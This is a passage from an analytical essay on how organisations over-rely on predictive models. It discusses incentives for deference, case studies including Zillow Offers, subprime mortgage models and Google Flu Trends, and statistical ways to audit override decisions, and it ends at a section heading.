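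Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, reach a more reassuring result for decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a borrower will default. People who receive advice may gather less information of their own, but their decisions don't get worse on average. When there are three or more possibilities, advice can make decisions worse on average. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's condition is mild, severe or of a kind that treatment would make worse. A doctor without advice would order tests, but advice can make her sure enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better decisions on average.

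Dell'Acqua's recruiter also faces a yes-or-no question, yet in his model advice can make her decisions worse. The two models differ on how much effort checking takes. Chen and colleagues assume that it depends on how much uncertainty a check removes, so someone who is nearly sure can check with little effort. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking takes the same effort however sure the recruiter is. His assumption fits the clothes buyer better, since ringing six shops takes her an hour whether she is 60% or 90% sure about the coats. Chen and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker knows how reliable the advice is, which the buyer doesn't after an unnoticed shift.

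An organisation can look for falling effort in its ordinary software logs. Dell'Acqua recorded how long recruiters spent on each application and which parts they opened, and most firms could do the same for loans or orders. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that some people will stop checking altogether while others carry on, so averages can mislead and it is better to look at each person separately. Less time per case does not prove over-reliance, but if nobody opens the shop reports any more, the organisation will not learn from them that tastes have changed.

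### Options that nobody sees

Staff can override only what the software shows them. The Dutch police system coloured a square on the map only if the square's predicted risk passed a threshold, and its developers trained it on the most frequently reported crimes because these supplied plenty of data. A rarer type of crime could have doubled in a neighbourhood without appearing on the map.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, ten of whom would be excellent, and a model passes the top 20 to a recruiter. In an ordinary year, the model's list includes eight of the ten. Then the work changes, and the list includes only three. The recruiter interviews carefully and hires an excellent candidate both times, so her record and the model's look unchanged. She had no chance to catch the seven wrong rejections, and a catch rate calculated from the 20 people she saw would leave them out.

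Rankings and default values leave more room for judgement, but they also steer it. A recruiter who has time for ten interviews will probably start at the top of the list. A buyer who opens an order form with 412 already filled in has to change the number to order any other quantity.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off. Park's experiments concern large language models bought from vendors, which give advice in words, so they bear on predictive models only by analogy. In 20 business scenarios with two options each, Park tested whether a change of context, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, could make a model reverse its recommendation. One model, Meta's Llama, was available in versions from before and after it was tuned towards values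 such as safety and honesty. The tuned version was much less able to shift its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

A retailer that rents a forecasting model may face a similar limit. It can change the threshold or the order in which products appear, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the organisation has delegated to a system whose limits someone else sets. Staff may then spend months adjusting the display when the forecasts are the problem.

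An organisation can easily count how often people choose an option the system did not list. If they never do, someone should check whether the software allows it and how many screens it takes. Exact matches with the system's recommendations can also indicate deference. If the system recommends ordering 412 coats, a buyer who had thought about the order herself might well choose roughly 400, but would seldom choose exactly 412.

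### Targets for agreement

Managers can also discourage staff from departing from a model. Amazon's retail division had a programme, known internally as "hands off the wheel", that moved forecasting, ordering and pricing from buyers to software. Spencer Soper reported on it for Bloomberg in 2018 and Alex Kantrowitz for *Harvard Business Review* in 2020, both drawing on people who had worked there. By these accounts, Amazon wanted its buyers to intervene less, and many moved to other work.

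The reporting does not establish whether the interventions that Amazon discouraged would have improved its orders. Many might not have, if its buyers were like the hiring managers who got worse results the more often they overruled a test. But when a firm discourages interventions, a low override rate no longer shows that buyers agree with the forecasts, because a buyer who thinks a coat forecast is wrong may still leave it alone.

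naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed care after hospital stays for people on private Medicare plans. Its model, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and former employees' accounts, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the model's forecast, and later within 1%. They also reported that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not on the tool.

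For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours, and no forecast of an individual's recovery is likely to be that precise. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager could let one patient stay longer, but only by sending others home sooner. Either way, such a narrow target would leave her almost no room to act on what she learned at the bedside.

In the same month, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint alleges that the company used the model in place of doctors' judgement, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if that figure is accurate, it is not the model's error rate, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and they may well be the ones with the strongest cases.

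In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, both based on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. The case then moved into discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge assumes for the sake of argument that the allegations are true, so he made no findings about how naviHealth's staff used the model.

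Such targets are usually written down, so the simplest check is to ask for staff scorecards. If a scorecard rewards staff for agreeing with the model but not for catching its errors, they will agree with it. If the scorecards are not available, another check is to measure how far decisions depart from the forecasts. If many differ by just under a round number, such as 3%, staff are probably working to a limit.

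### Who takes the blame

An organisation with no such target can produce the same behaviour by the way it treats mistakes. Suppose a buyer takes blame *F* for following a recommendation that turns out wrong, and blame *O* for overriding one that would have been right. If she thinks the model is wrong with probability *q*, and cares only about blame, she will override when

q·F > (1 − q)·O, or q > O / (O + F)

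If her boss blames her equally for a failed override and for wrongly following the model, she overrides whenever she thinks the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If he blames her three times as much for a failed override, she has to be 75% sure the model is wrong, and at nine times as much she has to be 90% sure. Either way, she won't act on frontline reports that leave her 70% sure it is wrong about the coats, although the firm would have gained if she had.

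*O* might be larger than *F* because one person is responsible for an override, while the data team, the vendor and the manager who bought the model share responsibility for a bad recommendation. A shift may widen the gap. If every buyer followed the model and ordered long coats, each can point to the others and say that nobody predicted the change, but a buyer who ordered short jackets on a hunch and was wrong has nobody to point to. This argument is based on incentives, and the size of the difference will vary between firms.

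An organisation can estimate how strongly it encourages deference by comparing what happened to the people responsible for two similarly serious mistakes, one made by following the model and one by overriding it. It can also check its forms, since many systems require a written reason for an override but none for an approval. There may be good grounds for recording the reason, but the requirement makes approval the safer choice for anyone in a hurry.

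### Deference that the record justifies

Staff may also defer because they have learned, correctly, that the model is usually right. A buyer who has seen 190 of its last 200 forecasts prove right can reasonably put the chance of an error at about 5%. Suppose she then gets a report from a shop, of a kind that is three times as likely when the forecast is wrong as when it is right. That raises the chance of an error to about 14%, and she should still approve the order. An observer who saw her read the warning and click "approve" anyway might wrongly conclude that she had automation bias.

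If conditions have changed and the model now gets 40% of forecasts wrong, the same report raises the chance of an error to 67%, and she should override the forecast. But her long experience makes the change hard to notice. If four of the next ten forecasts are wrong, the overall error rate she has seen rises only from 5% to 6.7%, because the 200 older forecasts far outnumber the new ones. She would have to give much more weight to recent results to notice the change.

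A low override rate or a short time per case therefore can't distinguish earned deference from the other kinds. A better clue is whether deference varies with the model's record. Buyers who are learning from results should check sock forecasts, which have been good for years, less than coat forecasts, which have been poor. They should also check more after a run of misses. If they approve both equally fast, and kept doing so through last winter's markdowns, something other than the record is probably making them defer.

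## Learning from cases in which markets or tastes moved

The clothes buyer is invented, but real organisations have also kept using a model while their market or their customers' habits changed. Reporters, economists and lawyers have examined some of these cases in detail, and their accounts show how a failure unfolds and who could have stopped it. They can't show how often models fail, because people chose these cases for their failures. A grocer whose forecasts held up, or a lender whose staff overrode a sound model and quietly lost money, is less likely to become a case study. Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they would have looked at the time.

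### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, has published automatic estimates of house prices, called Zestimates, since 2006. In April 2018 it began buying houses itself through a new business, Zillow Offers, which made owners quick cash offers, did light repairs on the houses and put them back on the market. Zillow planned to make its money from fees, and aimed to keep its profit or loss on each house within about 2%.

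At first, people at Zillow checked the algorithm's prices before the company made an offer on a house. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that local estate agents came up with their own figure, which Zillow compared with the algorithm's, and that a team at its Seattle head office then vetted the offer. Rich Barton became chief executive in February 2019 and wanted $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. Under him, Zillow cut back both checks to make offers faster. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate itself as its opening cash offer on some houses. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case by Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024), reports that Zillow also stopped its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's estimates and asked them to stop questioning those estimates.

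Zillow had a business case for relying on automation over experts. Experts cost money and take time, and margins were thin. In *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022), Jeremy Wacksman, Zillow's chief operating officer, said that home flipping needs a lot of automation to cover its fixed costs. But this meant giving up frontline knowledge. In *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* (Metz), Mike DelPrete, a property-technology strategist, said that an agent can look at a house and in one second spot a critical factor that no database contains.

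The models' first big error was to underestimate how fast house prices would rise in early 2021. Zillow's offers were therefore weak, and it bought fewer than 1,900 houses in the first quarter. Managers responded by raising the offers, sometimes to many thousands of dollars above the algorithm's price. Zillow then bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. Lambert describes one of the houses it bought, near Cincinnati, which the owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, asked $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000.

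On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing its home-buying business, cutting 2,000 jobs and writing down the value of its houses by up to $569 million, or about $30,000 a house. Zillow, its staff, its investors and outside analysts have explained the loss in different ways. It matters which explanation is right, because a bad forecast and a bad purchasing target need different remedies.

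Barton blamed the forecasts, saying in the announcement of the closure that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021). A spokesman told Metz that the difficulty was forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow's published accuracy figures were of little use for judging such forecasts, because they compare the Zestimate with the sale price on the day of the sale. By that measure, the median error was 1.9% for houses already on the market and 6.9% for others.

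A forecast several months ahead can cause a loss even if prices keep rising. Suppose a house is worth $350,000 in May. After four months, it will be worth about $379,000 if prices rise by 2% a month, or about $364,000 if they rise by 1%. A firm that pays based on 2% growth and gets 1% has overpaid by 4%, twice the margin Zillow allowed itself. Something like this seems to have happened. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, cites Bank of America figures for houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000. The number sold was 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth rate had since dropped to about 3%, and Zillow bought most heavily just after the peak.

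However, Zillow adjusted the prices its models recommended. Investors suing the company claim that managers added an average of 4% to 8% to offers between about June and August 2021, according to a ruling in the suit by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the houses it still held or had agreed to buy, according to Kahn. The two ranges are similar, but that does not show that the managers caused the whole loss.

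Some increase in Zillow's offers was justified. The company made nearly 6% on the houses it sold in the second quarter, well above its 2% limit, and Wacksman attributed a good part of this to rising prices. Its earlier offers had evidently been too low. Adding 4% in May might have been a reasonable correction if prices had kept rising as fast. Raising offers further over the summer, while sales growth was falling, is much harder to defend.

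The best evidence against blaming the market is how Zillow's competitors fared. Redfin, which also bought houses this way, began making more cautious offers in March 2021, and Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that none of Zillow's rivals suffered comparable losses in the same conditions. But the comparison doesn't show whether the rivals did better because of cautious managers or better models, and Gudigantala and Mehrotra accept that Zillow's models may have been less mature. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources also said faulty code was not to blame, but they included employees and competitors, who had as much reason to blame the executives as Barton had to blame the forecasts.

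A third possibility is adverse selection. Owners know about the damp in the cellar, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. So even a model that is right on average will overpay for the houses it actually buys. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and owners know exactly what their houses are worth and accept any offer above that. The average overpayment is then

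σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

Zillow's median error for houses not yet on the market was 6.9%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10% and an average overpayment of about 8%. With a median error of 1.9%, the average overpayment is about 2%. The true overpayments were probably lower, because owners are less sure of what their houses are worth than this calculation assumes, and Zillow inspected each house before its final offer.

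In February 2021 Zillow's chief analytics officer told Bloomberg Television that when owners turned Zillow down, their houses sold elsewhere for within 1% of its offer. That figure covers only houses Zillow didn't buy, and none of the accounts measures how much adverse selection cost it on the houses it did buy. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* that firms like Zillow protect themselves by buying only houses that are easy to value, which may be hard for a firm rushing to buy ten thousand houses a quarter. Owners had known more about their houses than Zillow did since 2018, so adverse selection alone can't explain why the big losses came in 2021. But it would have made raising offers more expensive, because owners were most likely to accept the offers that were most overpriced.

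When Zillow stopped making new offers in October 2021, two weeks before the closure, it first blamed a shortage of labour and a backlog of renovations. The backlog was real. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time Zillow took to resell a house rose from about 50 days for houses sold in March to 84 days by October. Business Insider put the cost of holding a house at about $225 a day, so 34 more days would cost about $7,700, a quarter of the write-down per house. The delay also meant that Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead. But Zillow may have caused much of the delay itself. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' suit, summarises their claim that Zillow cut both the scope of the repairs and the rates it paid, and that many contractors then took on less of its work or refused it.

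The managers' decision to buy so many houses at raised prices probably did the most damage. The forecasts gave them a reason to raise offers, and the backlog left them holding more houses when growth slowed. The evidence for this judgement is incomplete, and the sources are less independent than they seem, because the newspapers, the investors and the teaching case draw on some of the same former employees and on each other.

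No court has settled the question either. In 2022 the judge, who had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, let most of their claims proceed. An appeals court allowed them to sue as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from a legal foundation that had supported Zillow's petition.

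Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *What Went Wrong with Zillow?* that the system routinely overrode analysts' prices with automatic additions. Staff complained in meetings and on internal chat channels that Zillow was paying too much, and some were told that the model was working as intended. Very little of this looks like automation bias among the people who priced the houses. They had noticed the problem but had no power to correct it, so training them to be more sceptical of algorithms would not have helped.

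Management's earlier decision to do without the agents' figures comes closer to over-reliance, since it rested partly on confidence in the Zestimate. But management later overrode the models on thousands of houses at once, in the direction that helped it meet its purchasing target. By then it had already weakened the checks that might have shown it when to stop.

### Mortgages before 2008

Zillow's estimates, called Zestimates, also influence the prices they are supposed to predict. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured this with data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow updated its algorithm three times in 2019, which changed the Zestimates of houses that had not changed. A 1% higher Zestimate led owners to ask 0.73% more on average, and Zillow then used the asking prices to calculate new Zestimates.

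Errors in such a loop could in principle compound. In Fu and colleagues' simulations they died away, because each step passed on only part of the error. The same happened in the real market after March 2020. The first weeks of the pandemic pushed prices up in some neighbourhoods and down in others for no lasting reason, and the gaps closed within a few months.

The American mortgage market before 2008 had no such self-correction, according to Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015). Their paper, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, examines subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) issued between 1997 and 2006. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to look beyond the application form. A loan officer might learn that the applicant's employer is about to close, or that his wife is expecting a baby and plans to stop working. These facts don't go into the data, but they help the lender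 refuse bad loans or charge more for them.

Securitisation made it less valuable for lenders to know their borrowers. Lenders increasingly sold their loans, which banks bundled into securities for investors. The investors had never met the borrowers and priced the loans on recorded facts, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender got the same price for a loan to a borrower with a score of 640 whether or not his job was safe, so the lender gained nothing by finding out.

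As securitisation spread, lenders increasingly set interest rates on recorded facts alone, and the rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a statistical default model to loans from the years when securitisation was low and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error was worst for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little paperwork, for whom unrecorded information matters most.

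Let *s* stand for what only the loan officer could find out. The rate of default (*y*) among loans with the same recorded facts (*x*) is then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, s) · P(s|x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *s*, and P(s|x) is their distribution among the loans that lenders actually grant. Borrowers with a given *x* and *s* can be exactly as reliable as before. When lenders stop refusing applicants with a bad *s*, P(s|x) changes, and P(y|x) changes with it. This is a concept shift, and a model that contains only *x* will miss it.

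A made-up example shows why the errors occur where they do. Steady applicants default 5% of the time and shaky ones 25%. Lenders who investigate reject four out of five shaky applicants, while those who don't investigate accept everyone.

| Recorded profile | Share of applicants who are shaky | Defaults when lenders investigate | Defaults when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 8.3% | 15% |
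| Strong | 5% | 5.2% | 6% |

A model fitted to the third column will predict 8.3% for weak profiles, which is wrong by nearly seven percentage points, but its error for strong profiles will be less than one percentage point.

The investors' use of such models helped to cause this shift. The models worked on the early loans partly because loan officers had already screened out many of the worst risks. Once investors paid for loans according to recorded facts, this screening was no longer profitable, and the models became less accurate without it. Economists recognise this as a case of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern in past data can break down when people adapt to policies based on it. A retailer could cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it trained a model on years of sales that its buyers had shaped and then dismissed the buyers.

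Loan officers were in the best position to find out which loans were risky, but the lenders they worked for gained nothing from that information. Investors could refuse the loans but didn't know enough to tell which ones to refuse. This is a problem of incentives more than of automation bias, although investors might have been more careful if they had asked why the old default rates had been so low.

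The main rival explanation is the fall in house prices. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) examined what analysts wrote before the crash. In 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They understood quite well what a fall would do, but gave that scenario a probability of only 5%. On this account, the default models were adequate and the forecast of house prices was wrong. Falling prices also did the most harm to borrowers whose loans were large relative to the value of their houses, which is part of the pattern that Rajan and colleagues attribute to missing information.

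Evidence from credit scores is also disputed. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared loans to borrowers just above and just below a score of 620, a rule-of-thumb cutoff above which loans were easier to sell. The more easily sold loans defaulted 10% to 25% more often, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) reply that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for their own scrutiny, whether or not they meant to sell the loan, so the difference in defaults is weak evidence about the effect of securitisation.

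Rajan and colleagues say their mechanism explains only part of the failure, which seems right. Attributing the cost of the financial crisis to it would be a mistake. Their finding is more useful as a warning that a model can go wrong because people have started to rely on it, even without an outside shock.

### Shocks that everyone could see

The change in conditions in March 2020 was obvious without a statistical test. In a Bank of England survey reported in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), about 35% of banks said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The likely causes included rising unemployment and payment holidays, which let borrowers miss instalments by agreement. Payment holidays make it harder for a model to predict default, because a borrower in serious trouble and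 one who is only being cautious can look the same for months.

Unlike the other evidence here, the survey didn't start from a failure. It suggests that even a shock that large did no noticeable harm at most banks, at least in the first months. But the banks were assessing themselves, and a bank that hadn't yet seen its loans go bad could hardly know how wrong its predictions were. The survey also doesn't record whether staff kept accepting the models' output in the meantime.

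Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had faster feedback. It predicts whether a product will be on a shop's shelf when one of its shoppers comes to collect it. *Fortune*'s Jonathan Vanian reported in June 2020 that the predictions' accuracy had fallen from 93% to 61% as people stocked up on toilet paper and flour. The figures come from the company, and they don't show whether the model was wrongly predicting that products were in stock or that they had run out.

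The shoppers saw the empty shelves at once, and this information reached the model through the app in which they record whether they have found each item. Instacart retrained the model on about ten days of data instead of several weeks. A shorter period lets the model adapt faster but provides fewer observations of each product, so it would be a poor choice in a stable year. The clothes buyer couldn't easily do the same, because she has to wait months to learn how her coats sell, whereas Instacart learns within hours whether the flour was there.

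Some organisations stopped using a model. One American hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 after the change in its patients caused too many false alarms. Others temporarily put people back in charge. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Will Douglas Heaven, *MIT Technology Review*, 2020) describes a supplier of sauces and condiments in India whose automated stock system broke down when bulk orders came in. These organisations arguably did not over-rely on their models for long, but daily news coverage of the pandemic made the shift much easier to notice.

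A more recent case, in 2025, involved a much narrower change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs GDPNow, a model that estimates American economic growth in the current quarter before the official figures come out. Early that year, traders flew large amounts of gold into the United States in case new tariffs applied to it. Imports normally lower the model's estimate, but official statisticians leave gold held as an investment out of their growth figures. In a few days around the start of March, the model's estimate of annualised first-quarter growth dropped from more than 2% to −2.8%.

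Patrick Higgins, the economist who maintains the model, identified the gold as a cause within days. The bank's policy is to publish GDPNow's estimates without adjusting them by judgement, so it kept the original estimate and published a second one alongside it that excluded the gold. The gold was about as good a reason to depart from a model as Meehl's broken leg, because it was objective, easy to verify and plainly missing from the formula.

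On 29 April, the day before the first official figure came out, the original estimate was about −2.7% and the corrected one about −1.5%. The official figure was −0.3%. The correction had removed half of the error, but the rest had other causes, so even someone who knew exactly which fact the model lacked could still have been wrong by more than a percentage point. Publishing both estimates took the bank very little effort and let readers see how much of the estimated decline was due to gold. A buyer has to choose one number of coats to order, so for her, having two estimates would be only a first step.

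### Searches, songs and shoes

Habits usually change without attracting much attention. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also counted these visits, but its figures took about two weeks to appear. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Flu Trends overestimated the illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that at one point in the winter of 2012–13 its figure was more than double the CDC's.

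Some of the problems with Google Flu Trends came from how it was built. Google tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some were bound to match by chance. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, follow the flu season because basketball is also played in winter. Google's engineers removed such terms by hand, but the first version still missed the 2009 swine flu, which spread outside the usual season.

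People's searches also changed, for reasons that had little to do with flu. Lazer and colleagues suspect this was partly because Google had begun to suggest related searches, and later to list possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms, so a person with a cough might end up searching for flu treatments. Newspaper stories about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to look up the symptoms. Lazer and colleagues couldn't test these explanations fully because outsiders had no access to the data. If they are right about the suggested searches, one part of Google was changing the search behaviour that another part's model depended on, and nobody was responsible for connecting the two.

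The harm from Flu Trends' errors seems to have been small, because the CDC kept collecting its own data. A simple projection from the CDC's earlier data had errors about a third smaller than those of Flu Trends. The best remedy was to combine the two, which cut the errors to about half those of Flu Trends alone. The searches therefore still contained useful information, and discarding the model altogether would also have been a mistake. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. If the CDC had closed its reporting network in 2010 to save money, much as Zillow dispensed with most of its agents' valuations, there would have been no data to correct the model and much less chance of discovering that it was wrong.

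Popular music shows taste changing over decades. Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs in and out of the top charts*, analysed more than 500,000 songs released in the United Kingdom between 1985 and 2015. They trained a model to predict which songs would reach the charts, using software ratings of each song's sound for qualities such as happiness and suitability for a party. The model did better than chance using sound alone, and better still when they added whether the artist had recently had a hit.

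Songs in general became less happy over the thirty years, but the successful ones tended to be happier and more party-like than the rest. A record company that followed the trend in new releases could therefore have moved away from what listeners were buying. The hits changed before other songs did on some qualities and resembled older music on others. A model trained on past hits will go out of date faster for some qualities than for others, which makes it hard to say when it needs replacing.

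Knowing that an artist recently had a hit improves the forecast without revealing much about taste. Famous artists get more airplay and advertising, so the model may be predicting how much support a song will receive. If a record company used the forecast to decide which songs to promote, the promotion itself could make the forecast come true, and the company wouldn't find out whether the songs it rejected would have succeeded with the same support. However, the study tested its predictions on past songs and no company risked money on them, so it doesn't document a case of over-reliance.

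Nike's recent difficulties are weaker evidence still. The company had cut back its sales through other retailers in favour of its own shops and apps, where it could gather data on customers, and in 2019 it bought Celect, a demand-forecasting firm. Sales later disappointed, and in April 2024 its chief executive, John Donahoe, told CNBC that Nike had moved further away from other retailers than it intended. His admission was about where Nike sold its shoes, and he did not identify a wrong forecast or anyone at Nike who had accepted one. Selling through fewer independent shops may well have meant that fewer people told Nike what runners wanted, but competition and a shortage of new designs could explain the poor sales even if no model was at fault.

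## Measuring over-reliance, and what the measurements show

To find out whether its staff over-rely on a model, an organisation has to sort past decisions by whether the recommendation was right and whether staff accepted it. Suppose the retailer whose buyers may override its ordering model does this for 1,000 orders from ordinary weeks. The model was right on 900 orders, of which the buyers overrode 45, and wrong on 100, of which they overrode 30.

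| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers accepted** | 855 | 70 | 925 |
| **Buyers overrode** | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The buyers' catch rate is 30% (30 of the 100 wrong orders) and their false-override rate is 5% (45 of the 900 right ones). The final error rate is the 11.5% worked out earlier (115 of 1,000). A manager is more likely to see two other figures that take less work to produce. The override rate, 7.5% (75 of 1,000), comes straight from the ordering software. The share of overrides that were justified, 40% (30 of 75), requires results only for the orders that buyers changed.

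Now suppose tastes change and the model gets 400 of the next 1,000 orders wrong, while the buyers behave as before. They override 120 of the 400 wrong orders and 30 of the 600 right ones.

| Measure | 100 orders wrong | 400 orders wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Override rate | 7.5% | 15% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 40% | 80% |
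| Final error rate | 11.5% | 31% |

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, then

override rate = a·f + (1 − a)·c

share justified = (1 − a)·c / [a·f + (1 − a)·c]

The override rate and the justified share both depend on *a*, so neither measures the buyers' skill alone. A manager who saw the override rate double might think the buyers had lost confidence in the model, and one who saw the justified share double might think the buyers had become better judges. A manager who had data on only the first 1,000 orders might see that 60% of overrides made things worse and ban overrides just before the season when they would have prevented the most errors.

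The catch rate is imprecise when it is based on few wrong orders. With only 100, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate between about 21% and 39%. A buyer with eighty lines might meet eight wrong orders in a season, which is far too few to grade her on.

The catch rate also goes up if buyers simply override more of everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they act. It assumes that each order gives the buyer some degree of doubt, that her doubts about right and wrong orders follow two normal curves of equal width, and that she overrides when her doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the curves measures her skill:

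d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For a catch rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 5%, d′ is −0.52 + 1.64, or 1.12. Suppose a memo urges the buyers to be more sceptical, and they lower their threshold until they override 20% of right orders. With the same d′ they would now catch 61% of the wrong ones. Their catch rate has doubled, but the error rate in ordinary weeks goes from 11.5% to about 22%, and in shifted weeks it falls only from 31% to about 28%.

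An audit that measures acceptance by how much of a model's text people reuse can also largely miss their disagreement with its recommendations. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted reports for analysts in a security operations centre, where staff investigate alerts about possible intrusions. Analysts who struck out the assistant's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of its draft text, compared with 97.2% for those who let the recommendation stand.

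### The judgement before the advice

The audit table can't show what the buyers would have ordered without the model. Suppose two retailers both have a catch rate of 30%, meaning that their buyers override 30 of the model's 100 wrong orders, and that the buyers had written down their own figures before seeing the model's. At the first retailer, the buyers' own figures were right for 60 of those orders, so they gave up a right answer at least 30 times. At the second, their figures were right for only 30, and they may have kept to all of them. Only the first retailer's buyers clearly deferred to the model. The second retailer's buyers mostly didn't know the right figure, and would gain more from reading the shop reports than from a warning about automation.

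For quantities, a recorded first figure also shows how far the model moved someone. If a buyer would have ordered 250 coats, sees the model's 400 and orders 340, she has moved 90 of the 150 coats between the two figures. Researchers who study advice call this fraction, here 0.6, the weight of advice. The weight that would make her errors smallest is

w = (σ_b² − ρσ_bσ_m) / (σ_b² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_bσ_m)

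where σ_b and σ_m are the typical sizes of the buyer's and the model's errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. If she is typically off by 20%, the model by 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.8. If a shift pushes the model's typical error up to 40%, the best weight drops to 0.2. A buyer who gives the model 0.6 throughout would therefore be under-relying on it before the shift and over-relying on it afterwards.

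The correlation between the two errors is easy to forget. Suppose she and the model both rely heavily on last winter's sales, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If her error is 20% and the model's is 10%, the best weight on the model is exactly 1, because her figure adds no useful information to the model's. She might well still be reassured when the two figures agree.

Recording first figures takes time, and people may stick to a number because they have written it down. A retailer could therefore ask for first figures on only a random sample of orders, perhaps one in ten.

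### Loans that nobody made

The audit also depends on eventually learning whether each recommendation was right. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty, which arises when the decisions under study determine which outcomes (labels) are observed.

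Suppose a lender's model recommends granting 800 loans. Staff refuse 60 of these and grant the other 740, of which 37 default. The lender knows it has 37 cases of over-reliance. To calculate the catch rate, the share of the model's bad recommendations that staff refused, it also needs to know how many of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted. Its records don't show this, and would be the same whether staff had refused people at random or with excellent judgement. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 60 would have defaulted, to 62%, if all of them would have. It is 7.5% if the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same 5% rate as the accepted ones, and 45% if half of them would have defaulted.

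When the model recommends refusing an applicant, the lender finds out whether that person repays only if staff override the model and grant the loan. It can't tell which of the refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't count how often staff were wrong to follow the model's advice to refuse. If a shift has made the model too pessimistic about self-employed people, for example, the lender's own records may never show it.

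One remedy is to compare strict and lenient decision-makers who receive similar cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with New York's bail judges. Another is to grant a few of the refused loans at random. A lender whose staff overrode 600 recommendations to lend in a year might grant 60 of those loans anyway. If 18 defaulted, the default rate among all 600 would probably lie between 18% and 42%. That range is wide, and getting it would mean making 18 bad loans, but without the test the lender would have no estimate. The lender would have to repeat the test after conditions shifted.

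The clothes buyer has a milder version of the problem. If she approves the model's order for 400 coats and sells 150, she knows the model was wrong. But if she cuts the order to 150 and sells them all, she doesn't know whether 160 or 400 customers wanted one. How fast they sold gives her a clue, but she will still have weaker evidence of her successful overrides than of her failures to override.

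### Planted errors and chest X-rays

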